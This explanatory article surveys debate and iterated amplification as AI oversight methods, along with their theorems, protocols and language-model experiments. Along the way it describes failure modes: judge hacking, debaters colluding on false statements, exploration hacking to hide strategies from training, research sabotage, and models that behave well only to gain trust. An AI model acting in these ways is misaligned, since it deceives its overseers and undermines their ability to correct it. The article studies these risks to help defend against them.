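# Safety properties that debate and amplification lost as capability techniques, and whether they can be restored

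## The two proposals and their four safety properties

Debate and iterated amplification are AI alignment methods for training systems on tasks that people cannot check for themselves. OpenAI researchers proposed both in 2018.

A machine-learning system improves by following a training signal, such as a correct label or a score. Sometimes a program can supply the signal, for example by counting the points in a game of Go, and sometimes a person can, by demonstrating the task or rating an attempt. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes harder tasks "beyond human scale", such as economic policy and the security of a large computer network, which no single person can do or reliably judge. Developers could train on an easier measure instead, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system that optimizes hard for such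 a measure may learn to make things look better than they are. Debate and amplification are attempts to build a better signal from people's limited judgement.

Developers of language models (AI systems that produce text) have since adopted methods that look much like the two proposals, mostly to make their models more capable. In these methods, models discuss a question with each other, grade each other's answers, or compete against copies of themselves. But the 2018 safety arguments depended on particular features of the training set-up, and a method can resemble the proposals without having those features.

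### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines a game with five steps. Two AI agents see a question. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The last step makes the game zero-sum, with each agent maximising its own chance of winning.

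Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it expects that no further statement would change the judge's mind. Switching to Hawaii would not help Alice, because a new answer concedes that Bali beat Alaska. If both agents play well, the judge only has to follow one line of argument, rather than survey every destination and consideration. Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge with little computing power can settle very hard problems by watching two perfect players.

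Debate is a training method. Once training is over, Irving and colleagues wrote, "it suffices to stop after step 2", where the agent states its answer without an opponent or judge. (An agent could still simulate a debate to strengthen its answer, but the scheme does not require it.) Any gain in honesty therefore has to come from the many training games in which a false answer risked exposure and defeat. If several models discuss a question at inference (when a model is run rather than trained) and no training follows, the discussion may improve that one answer, but it gives no model a lasting incentive to be honest.

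Dialogue systems in 2018 were not good enough to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. After training on randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image each claimed a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance; without that rule, accuracy fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

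The result is encouraging but narrow. The players could not fake a pixel, whereas a debater using words can make things up. They also had more information than the judge rather than more ability, which Irving and colleagues described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". A search program chose the moves, so the experiment gives evidence about good play in the game but not about whether training would lead agents to it.

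### Amplification and distillation

Amplification begins with a person, H, and a model, X. H receives a question that is too hard to answer directly, splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of X, and assembles an answer from the replies. H and the copies together form a stronger system than H or X alone. The next step is distillation, which trains a fast model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system. X learns from the combined system's questions and answers until it can give such answers by itself. H can then use the improved X for harder questions, and the loop repeats. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model, H′, to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and used H′ to generate the training data for X.

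One of the test tasks for amplification, restated with playing cards, shows how the loop works. A deck of 64 cards is always shuffled in the same way, and the question is where a given card ends up after 12 shuffles. H can look up where any card goes in a single shuffle, and knows that 12 shuffles are 6 shuffles done twice. At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only questions about two or three shuffles, using lookups alone. X learns those answers. H can then work out where a card lands after six shuffles by asking X where it lands after three, then where a card in that position lands after three more. Once X has learned the answers for six shuffles, H can answer for twelve by asking X two questions about six. Each stage roughly doubles the number of shuffles X can handle, and five stages cover every number up to 63. (In the real experiment the stages overlapped, because collecting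 answers and training X ran in parallel.) The trained X gives the card's position directly. As in debate, the elaborate procedure is used only during training.

Shuffles have a right answer that anyone could compute, but a comparison of two designs for a public transit system, another of the paper's examples, does not. Copies of X can estimate the costs, identify groups of passengers whom a design would serve badly, and search for risks, but somebody has to decide how much each of these matters. Christiano and colleagues wanted X to learn such value judgements at the same time as the skill, so they kept a person in the loop, and the objective is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies of X."

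They tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, including the permutation task behind the card example and finding the shortest path through a network. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used roughly twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples.

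### Four properties

The case that debate and amplification would be safe as well as effective rested on four properties. Debate has a weak judge and zero-sum incentives that favour honesty. The other two properties, that distillation preserves alignment and that humans can check and correct, belong mainly to amplification.

A weak judge is one less capable than the agents it judges. Irving and colleagues hypothesised that good play would yield honest information "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge", assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a later study with language models as debaters, states the aim of this line of research as to "empower a less capable evaluator to oversee a more capable model". Without this property, only a judge as capable as the debaters could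 tell who is right, so people could no longer judge once AI systems overtook them. Someone would first have to build a trustworthy judge of equal ability, which is the problem Irving and colleagues wanted to solve.

Their central claim about incentives is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, they hoped, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at equilibrium, where neither agent gains by changing only its own strategy. The zero-sum rule matters because nobody can write down a definition of honesty for the agents to satisfy. If the trainers rewarded both agents for seeming honest, the two could collude on false statements that sound consistent. The zero-sum rule prevents this because each agent gains by exposing the other's lies.

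But the rule favours truth only as long as the central claim holds. Where a lie is easier to tell than to expose, the same payoffs reward the better liar, and an agent can learn to win the judge's approval without being right, which is called judge hacking. Irving and colleagues also needed the agents to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. They suggested using copies of the same model and letting each agent choose its answer, so that neither had to defend a falsehood. The MNIST experiment tested the game without this free choice, since it assigned one agent to lie.

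Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, lists among the necessary conditions that "The Distill procedure robustly preserves alignment". Training under an aligned overseer should produce a faster model that behaves as the overseer would and picks up no aims of its own. Cotra's condition for amplification is that a person working with many copies of an aligned model must form an aligned system. Together the two conditions support an argument by induction. The first model imitates a person, the person and copies of that model oversee the training of the second, and so on, with each step preserving alignment. One bad step undermines all the later ones, because a model with a wrong aim becomes part of the overseer for its successor.

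Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let its overseers inspect, correct and stop it, and to help them do so. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano wrote that he wanted AI systems that would help him "correct any mistakes I made" and remain "informed about the AI's behavior". He also argued that corrigibility tends to sustain itself. He expected the combined system's values to drift a little as it grew more powerful, and he relied on corrigibility to catch the drift. Without it, small errors accumulate and the system does not tend to help anyone find them.

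This property also depends on an overseer who can do the checking. In his comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an explanatory essay, Christiano described the overseer as a team of a human and AI systems, because an unaided human would not understand what the model was doing. The essay adds that the overseer needs to know why the model chose an action as well as which action it chose, since a model might behave well only to gain trust. In one version of amplification that Hubinger analysed in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), inspection is a separate step in which the person and the copies of the model periodically examine the model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using tools that reveal its inner workings.

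### What the 2018 papers already conceded

Irving and colleagues' debate proposal already used a model to judge most of the games, because human time is expensive. They proposed training this model on human judgements to predict the human verdict, and it did not have to be as capable as the debaters. Developers could also show the same debate to the model and to a person and measure how closely their verdicts matched. Hubinger similarly allowed a model to play the human's part some of the time in amplification. A language model that grades answers using its general training and a written instruction is different, because its verdicts need not rest on any human judgement of debates, and it may be as strong as the models it grades or stronger.

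The amplification experiments involved no people; a hand-written algorithm split the questions. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), that getting the training signal from humans "introduces complications" and that it had left this for later. The five tasks show that the loop can be stable and need fairly little computation. They do not show whether people can split up realistic tasks, or whether values survive distillation, since a question about shuffled cards has no values in it. Human oversight in amplification was still a plan in 2018, so later methods cannot have discarded a working version of it.

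Christiano and colleagues also defined amplification as using "no external reward function". This separates it from expert iteration, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which has nearly the same loop: the program uses its model to search for better moves, trains the model to predict what the search found, and repeats. In Go, the rules provide an external reward by determining who won. Christiano and colleagues noted that when such a measure exists, a person does not need to define the task by splitting it up. The present-day equivalent is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model learns by trial and error while a program checks its answers against a key, a test or a proof checker. RLVR is closer to AlphaGo Zero than to amplification, so the absence of a human is only weak evidence that something was lost between amplification and RLVR.

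### Descent and resemblance

The word "descendant" is useful for any later method that takes over the structure of debate or amplification, whether or not its authors cite the 2018 papers. But a similar structure doesn't show that a method lost a safety property, because a method cannot lose a property it was never meant to have. Descent is documented where the authors name one of the two proposals as a source of their design, or say they are pursuing the same goal of supervising systems that people cannot supervise directly. An entry in a list of related work does not establish descent. Where the record shows only resemblance, it is accurate to say that a method lacks a property, but not that it lost one.

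The best-known form of debate among language models resembles the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues but did not grow out of it. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds until they agreed. Their goal was more accurate answers, and they drew on Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes intelligence as the work of many simple parts. They cited Irving and colleagues as similar work but noted that a human judges the 2018 game, while their own models reach a consensus. Their method also has no winner or loser and involves no training.

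Later papers have blurred the difference. *ART* (2026), on checking claims with language models, introduces debate through the 2018 proposal and then lists Du and colleagues' method among its "recent implementations". *Elenchus* (2026), on building knowledge bases through dialogue, puts both in one family and describes debate as producing "a consensus answer" while a human selects between positions. Neither design has both features; the consensus comes from the cooperative method and the human selector from the 2018 game.

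A shared purpose with debate and amplification is easier to show for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces the human who judges which of two answers is better, and its judgments shape the reward. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the term and trained an assistant to be harmless using about ten written principles and no human labels for harm. The paper presents the work as a way to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, so it is fair to judge it by the safety properties. It also says that the approach might keep working, provided that the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to that of the system it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned. This condition rules out a weak judge from the start and requires some other means of keeping the judge aligned.

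## What the proofs about debate show

The hope in 2018 was that a weak judge could get honest answers from stronger debaters. Theorists study this mathematically by replacing the human judge with a simple computer program, assuming that both debaters play perfectly, and working out which questions the program would then decide correctly. Irving and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind. Later papers have examined how much of the result still holds when the debaters have limited computing power and human judgement is fallible.

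### A simple judge and two perfect players

The judge in the theorem is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent may give the judge a piece of evidence, such as the solution to a puzzle, the judge can also settle the questions in NP, where the answer is yes if some piece of evidence x passes the judge's check. With two opposed agents, Alice must make a statement x that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. Each extra round adds another statement and reply. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of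 moves belongs to this class.

Irving and colleagues illustrated this by counting prime numbers, and a small example shows how little the judge has to do. There are six primes below 16, but Alice claims there are seven. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Suppose she correctly claims four below 8, but claims three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to divide her three between 8–11 and 12–15. She says one and two. Bob picks 12–15, which contains only one prime, 13. Alice then claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, Bob picks 14–15, and she has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add up Alice's counts at each step and check one number at the end. If Alice had started with six, all her later counts could have been true, and Bob would have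 had no false count to pick.

Each round halves the range, so a count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, takes 100 rounds. The same trick works for any computation that needs little memory, even one with an exponential number of steps. Alice states what the memory contains at the halfway point, Bob says which half of the run is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. (This version requires a computation without randomness.)

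The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob can compute anything. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect trained models to handle all of PSPACE. They took from it that the judge's weakness need not be the limit on what debate can supervise.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must read to decide correctly. For example, if the answer comes from a circuit with about a million logic gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 20 bits, and then three more bits for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. In general, the questions that debate can settle efficiently are exactly those where the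 judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which allows the judge some fixed advice for each question length.) If every bit of the question matters, no protocol can do much better, because a judge who reads k bits can react to at most 2ᵏ different positions and so must read at least log n bits.

### Debates that end too early

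A real judge may lack the patience to hear a debate to its end. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, called a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is correct whenever both debaters play optimally. They studied a simple case modelled on the 2018 digit experiment. The world is a list of features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Each debater reveals one feature per round, and the judge updates on the evidence without error. Each debater's reward is the distance between its opponent's answer and the judge's final estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and that estimate.

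Such a debate is truth-promoting if it has at least as many rounds as there are features relevant to the question, since either debater can then reveal all of them without help. With fewer rounds it can fail badly. For example, the question might be whether an odd number of three switches are on, when each is equally likely to be on or off. In a two-round debate, the honest side can reveal only two switches. If the opponent reveals only irrelevant facts, the judge's estimate stays at one half, because the third switch could tip the answer either way. Both debaters then do best to answer "one half", even though neither has lied and the judge has made no mistake. That answer is as far from the truth as an ideal reasoner's estimate can be in this case.

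Pointing, as in the circuit example, avoids this problem because the judge never needs to see all the evidence, but it works only if Bob knows where to point.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a case in which the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the false claim in it. The problem had already turned up in debate experiments with people. In the standard illustration, Alice claims that a large number x is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to learn quickly that x is not prime, but the test does not produce the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice splits the numbers below x into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he cannot tell which. If he picks an interval, Alice splits it again.

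This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, states that Bob "can do no better than random guessing". If Alice makes ten subclaims in each of ten rounds and only one path leads to the flaw, Bob has a one in ten billion chance of finding it by guessing. The judge also has no good rule for deciding such a debate. Siding with Alice whenever Bob fails to find an error rewards obfuscation, but siding with Bob anyway punishes long, honest arguments.

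The 2018 theorem does not apply here because it assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and could therefore factor x. The two debaters are equally able, as the 2018 proposal required, and both know that the answer is false, but the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie still fails.

### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by dropping the recursive splitting. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step, and a human checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial computing power and wins even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements is constant, so a human rater checking a contract drafted by a language model would see the same small number of sentences whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand.

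The proof treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. A known theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a simple judge of any true claim in PSPACE, but the theorem fails when the computation relies on such an oracle. Two debaters are useful because competition between them lets the judge check these computations.

People do not always give the same answer, so the 2023 paper also covers an oracle whose answers vary. Its example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning, where someone must decide which studies have obvious flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of raters would agree that it is flawed. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The result holds only for tasks where a small change in the raters'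 probabilities changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements needed grows with K².

This protocol requires a written-out argument, all of which a person with enough time could in principle check. It therefore saves human labour but does not extend to questions that have no such argument. It also continues after training ends, whereas the 2018 scheme could stop then. When the trained model works on a new task, Bob still looks for errors, without human help, and the user trusts Alice's answer only if Bob raises no objection.

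### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, brings recursion back but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, revised 2026). Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she is right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns a reward and he loses the same amount. A human judges the last subclaim.

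Bob can now express uncertainty when he faces an obfuscated argument. If one of q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, he gives each a probability of 1/q of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 1/q and her reward is tiny. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1/q².

The protocol must also let an honest Alice win, which requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose the conclusion is that most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning it means overturning a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. A chain of q steps that fails if any one step fails has a ρ of q. Bob can defeat a correct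 but fragile argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many of its steps. The protocol then rejects a true answer, which makes it less useful but does not lead it to accept false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that future systems might use a proof checker for mathematical claims, which depend on every step, and keep this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

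The guarantee is weaker than in the earlier theorems in two respects. First, it holds on average over a set of questions, so Alice learns to be right on all but a small fraction of them, but the judge may be wrong about any particular one. Second, it relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. For each dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, Bob has a strategy that limits her reward, but he may need a different one each time.

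Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, that is about a billion. The proof constructs his strategy using the true answers at every step, so nobody could carry out the construction. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not whether training would find him. Researchers have since tried to train models in this game with reinforcement learning. For such training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

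The July 2026 revision also corrected an error in the main theorem. The earlier version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and the new one uses the separate probability of each subclaim.

### Attacking the structure of the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both weaknesses for the same class of stable problems. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to single subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once, or draw a subclaim at random and continue the debate there. After d rounds a human judges the subclaim that remains.

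Suppose the question is whether most of 99 papers support some assumption, and Alice says that 66 do. If the true answer is no, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob does not need to know which, because a random draw from the 66 finds a false one about a quarter of the time. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim would change the result, and a random draw might find it only once in 50 tries, so Bob would object that the argument is too sensitive.

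The general rule uses a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is critical if changing all of its answers together would change the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every critical set has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. In the example with 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so the sum is just under 4. Bob draws subclaims at random, with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims form a critical set, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing one. Over d rounds, he has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of drawing a false subclaim every time and so catching her.

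Honesty is a dominant strategy here, the best choice whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins. If her answer is false, Bob wins with near certainty over enough repetitions, and this holds for each question, not only on average. He has to understand how her argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which part is wrong.

A debate may have to be repeated many times to catch a lie. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, a lie may be caught in only one debate in 1,024. Checking every subclaim would take far more work, about 9.5 billion checks if each claim split into 99 subclaims in each of five rounds. But debate would still give a weak signal for training, since a liar might win a thousand games before losing one.

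Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgement as a black box. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that may be wrong with probability ε must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ times, which is about 820 times in the example with an error rate of 10%. The bound covers Bob and the judge together, and in a real system most of Bob's consultations would be his own predictions of what a person would say. It is therefore compatible with the constant number of human checks in doubly-efficient debate, where the debaters work through the entire argument themselves. A protocol can shift consultations from the human to the debaters, but it can't reduce the total below the bound. Doing so would require an assumption about how human judgement works internally, and Li and colleagues thought it implausible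 that one could read it like the code of a program.

### What the payoffs do when the judge is fallible

Except in the case of varying raters, all these theorems count the human answer to the last small question as the truth. A game with one answer and one possible attack shows what depends on this assumption. A proposer gives an answer, which is true or false, and a critic either attacks it or stays silent. The judge accepts any unattacked answer with probability 0.9, because she cannot tell true from false without help. An attack lowers the chance of acceptance to 0.7 if the answer is true and to 0.2 if it is false. The last column of the table is for a second judge, whom critics can mislead with spurious attacks, which are objections to flaws that do not exist.

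| Answer | Critic silent | Critic attacks | Critic attacks, judge falls for spurious attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| False | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under zero-sum rewards, the proposer gains when the judge accepts the answer and the critic gains when she rejects it. With the first judge, the critic always attacks, since this raises the chance of rejection from 0.1 to 0.3 for a true answer and to 0.8 for a false one. The proposer expects the attack and so tells the truth, which has a 0.7 chance of being accepted, compared with 0.2 for a falsehood.

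If both agents instead get the same reward whenever the judge accepts, an attack can only reduce the critic's own reward, so the critic stays silent. The judge is as perceptive as before, but she never hears the attacks that would have helped her, and every answer has a 0.9 chance of acceptance. A silent critic is in equilibrium with either a truthful or a lying proposer, and the rewards favour neither. If finding the true answer takes any effort, the proposer does better by making one up.

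With the second judge, zero-sum rewards fail too. The critic still attacks everything, and the proposer gets 0.2 whether its answer is true or false. If spurious attacks worked slightly better than real ones, the proposer would do better by lying. Its incentive to be truthful is how much more often the judge accepts attacked true answers than attacked false ones. That difference is positive only if the judge can tell good attacks from bad ones.

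Under the block-sensitivity protocol, the gap between how often honest and false answers win can be very small. With five rounds, an honest answer always wins, but a false one can win up to 99.9% of the time. Random human errors that affect both sides equally narrow this gap only slightly. But if people wrongly rejected honest subclaims just over one time in a thousand, and made no such mistakes about the liar's subclaims, the incentive could shift to favor lying.

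### From theorems to a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to argue in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to show that training has brought the debaters close to the equilibrium of the game, that the system is rarely wrong at such an equilibrium, that its error rate stays low in deployment, and that the company can tolerate that rate.

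Theorems about debate bear on the claim about errors at equilibrium. A separate problem, exploration hacking, could stop training from reaching equilibrium. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a counterargument it wants to hide from people. One possible test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she was not exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues listed this and other ideas but wrote that they did not yet know how to get a firm guarantee.

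Their claims about deployment relied on continued training and on low stakes, meaning that a small number of bad decisions could not do much damage before the next round of training. In their example, one copy of the system answers questions but cannot run code. Another works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a report, and is then reset. They also excluded questions that involve value judgements, so the case would not cover comparing two public transit plans, one of the original examples for amplification. They concluded that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

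Together, the theorems and the safety-case sketch imply that a practical system would have to meet the following conditions:

- People, or the model that stands in for them, judge the final small claims reliably, and their mistakes do not systematically favour one side. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works if the oracle is wrong about some questions. Even trained judges show anchoring and hindsight bias, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a study of rhetorical tactics in debate, points out.
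- The judge is capable enough to follow the exchange. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2019 argument by Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.
- The critic gains when the proposer loses, and real flaws persuade the judge more often than invented ones.
- The honest debater can answer the subclaims on which its case rests, and its opponent has enough computing power to respond.
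- The question has at least one argument that does not collapse when a single subclaim turns out to be wrong. Otherwise the debaters must write out every step, or a program must check the fragile parts.
- Training brings the agents close to the equilibrium that the proof describes, and neither agent avoids strategies that would have earned it a high reward.
- The developers can pay for enough debates and human judgements, which in the recursive protocols means a number that grows as ρᵈ.
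- Training continues during deployment, and no handful of errors can cause serious harm before it takes effect.

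## Cooperative debate among language models

The theorems describe contests in which one debater wins by defeating the other's claim. Most of what machine-learning researchers call multi-agent debate is closer to a discussion. In the method of Du and colleagues, for example, copies of a model revise their answers until they agree. Researchers have compared such discussions with ways of getting accurate answers that use less compute, and since 2025 they have also measured how often the agents persuade each other to abandon correct answers.

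### How the discussion works

A word problem from Du and colleagues shows the procedure. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Two copies of a model separately calculate the total number of gems. One guesses 225, and the other works out the correct answer, 595. A program then pastes each solution into the other copy's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The first copy now uses the correct number of rubies, 140, but it gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. The second keeps its answer. After another exchange, both give 595.

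In the main experiments, three copies of the model debated for two rounds, and Du and colleagues took the majority answer if the copies still disagreed. The prompt gave each copy the others' solutions as extra information or advice and did not ask it to attack them. The models were "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback. A prompt that made them slower to accept the others' answers led to longer discussions and better final answers.

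Discussion among copies of a 2023 version of ChatGPT raised accuracy from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic and from 77.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Voting without discussion gave 75.0% on arithmetic and 81.0% on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the margins of error were about as large as discussion's lead over voting. Du and colleagues also found that discussion sometimes led the group to the right answer when every copy was wrong at first, an error that a vote could not have corrected.

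The discussion involves no training, but Du and colleagues suggested two ways to train on its results. Distilling the group's final answers into a single model would save the compute needed for further debates. The debates could also generate new training data, letting a model improve itself in a loop.

### Opponents, judges and referees

In the same month, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version with assigned opponents. It was meant to fix a different problem, that a model reviewing its own answer tends to stick to it. One agent answers, a second is instructed to disagree, and a third judges, ending the debate when it finds a good solution. In one example, the agents must work out how many times a circle turns if it rolls once around another circle three times as wide. The first agent says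 three, the second points out that the trip around the larger circle adds a turn, and the judge correctly settles on four. On 200 counter-intuitive questions like this, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a vote over several answers and 37.0% with debate.

This looks much more like the 2018 game, but Liang and colleagues did not cite it, and they told both sides that the objective was to find the correct answer. Requiring the two sides to disagree on every point produced worse results than moderate disagreement did. Liang and colleagues speculated that such a debate becomes more about winning than finding the truth.

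They also tried a judge weaker than the debaters, on a translation test that professional translators scored from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 alone averaged about 3.42 over the 1,000 test sentences. Debate between two copies raised this to 3.69 when GPT-3.5 was also the judge. Most of that gain disappeared when the judge was Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, and the average was 3.47.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has language-model referees with different personas discuss which of two answers is better, then vote or average their scores. On 80 questions, two discussing referees matched the human verdict 60.0% of the time with ChatGPT, compared with 53.8% for a single referee. With GPT-4 the figures were 63.8% and 61.3%, a difference of two questions. Individual human annotators averaged 71.7%. Referees who all had the same persona did no better than a single referee.

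Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argued in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that agents told to compete send misleading messages in order to win, while agents told to seek consensus drop useful disagreements too early. They proposed a collaborative protocol, a non-zero-sum game that encourages informative and truthful messages, and reported that it consistently beat both competitive and consensus-seeking debate on tasks such as finding errors.

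Their criticism of competition does not refute the 2018 proposal, in which debaters learn over many games that misleading messages lose. The collaborative protocol works as long as the agents are willing to be truthful, but if developers later trained them on a shared reward for the judge's approval, no agent would have a motive to refute its partner.

### Nine answers and a vote

Three agents that each answer once and then revise twice make nine model calls. The natural comparison is with the most common of nine independent answers, a method called self-consistency. Du and colleagues compared their debates with a vote over only three answers.

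*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated Du and colleagues' GSM8K experiment with the same prompts and a version of GPT-3.5, but used all 1,319 test problems instead of 100. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Answers generated per problem | Debate among three agents | Independent answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (no revision yet) | 82.5% |
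| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

With nine answers each, voting solved about 69 more problems than debate. The second revision did not improve debate's results, while three more independent answers still improved the vote. Comparing the methods by number of calls also understates the compute debate uses, because each agent has to read the other two solutions before each revision. The three agents read twelve solutions in total over two revisions, while independent answers require no such reading. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a study of small open models, makes this asymmetry one of its main objections to debate and recommends that each agent correct its own work in isolation.

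*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison, testing several debate and non-debate methods with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, from medical licensing exams to chess. No method was best on all seven. On the medical exam questions, Du and colleagues' method reached 64% in its best configuration, Medprompt (which combines worked examples with a vote) reached 65%, and a plain vote reached 60%. On 50 of the counter-intuitive puzzles, rewritten as multiple-choice questions, Liang and colleagues' method scored 52% at best and a plain vote scored 56%, so the advantage they had reported disappeared.

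Smit and colleagues also found that debate depends heavily on its settings. They added an instruction to "agree with the other agents X% of the time" and varied X. On a set of medical questions, this improved Liang and colleagues' method by about 15% and Du and colleagues' by about 5%. With X at 90, the method with an assigned opponent went from worst to best on the full medical exam. On the counter-intuitive puzzles, more disagreement helped instead. Debate therefore worked best on medical questions when the opponent rarely disagreed, which is a reasonable setting for accuracy but would defeat the purpose of the 2018 game.

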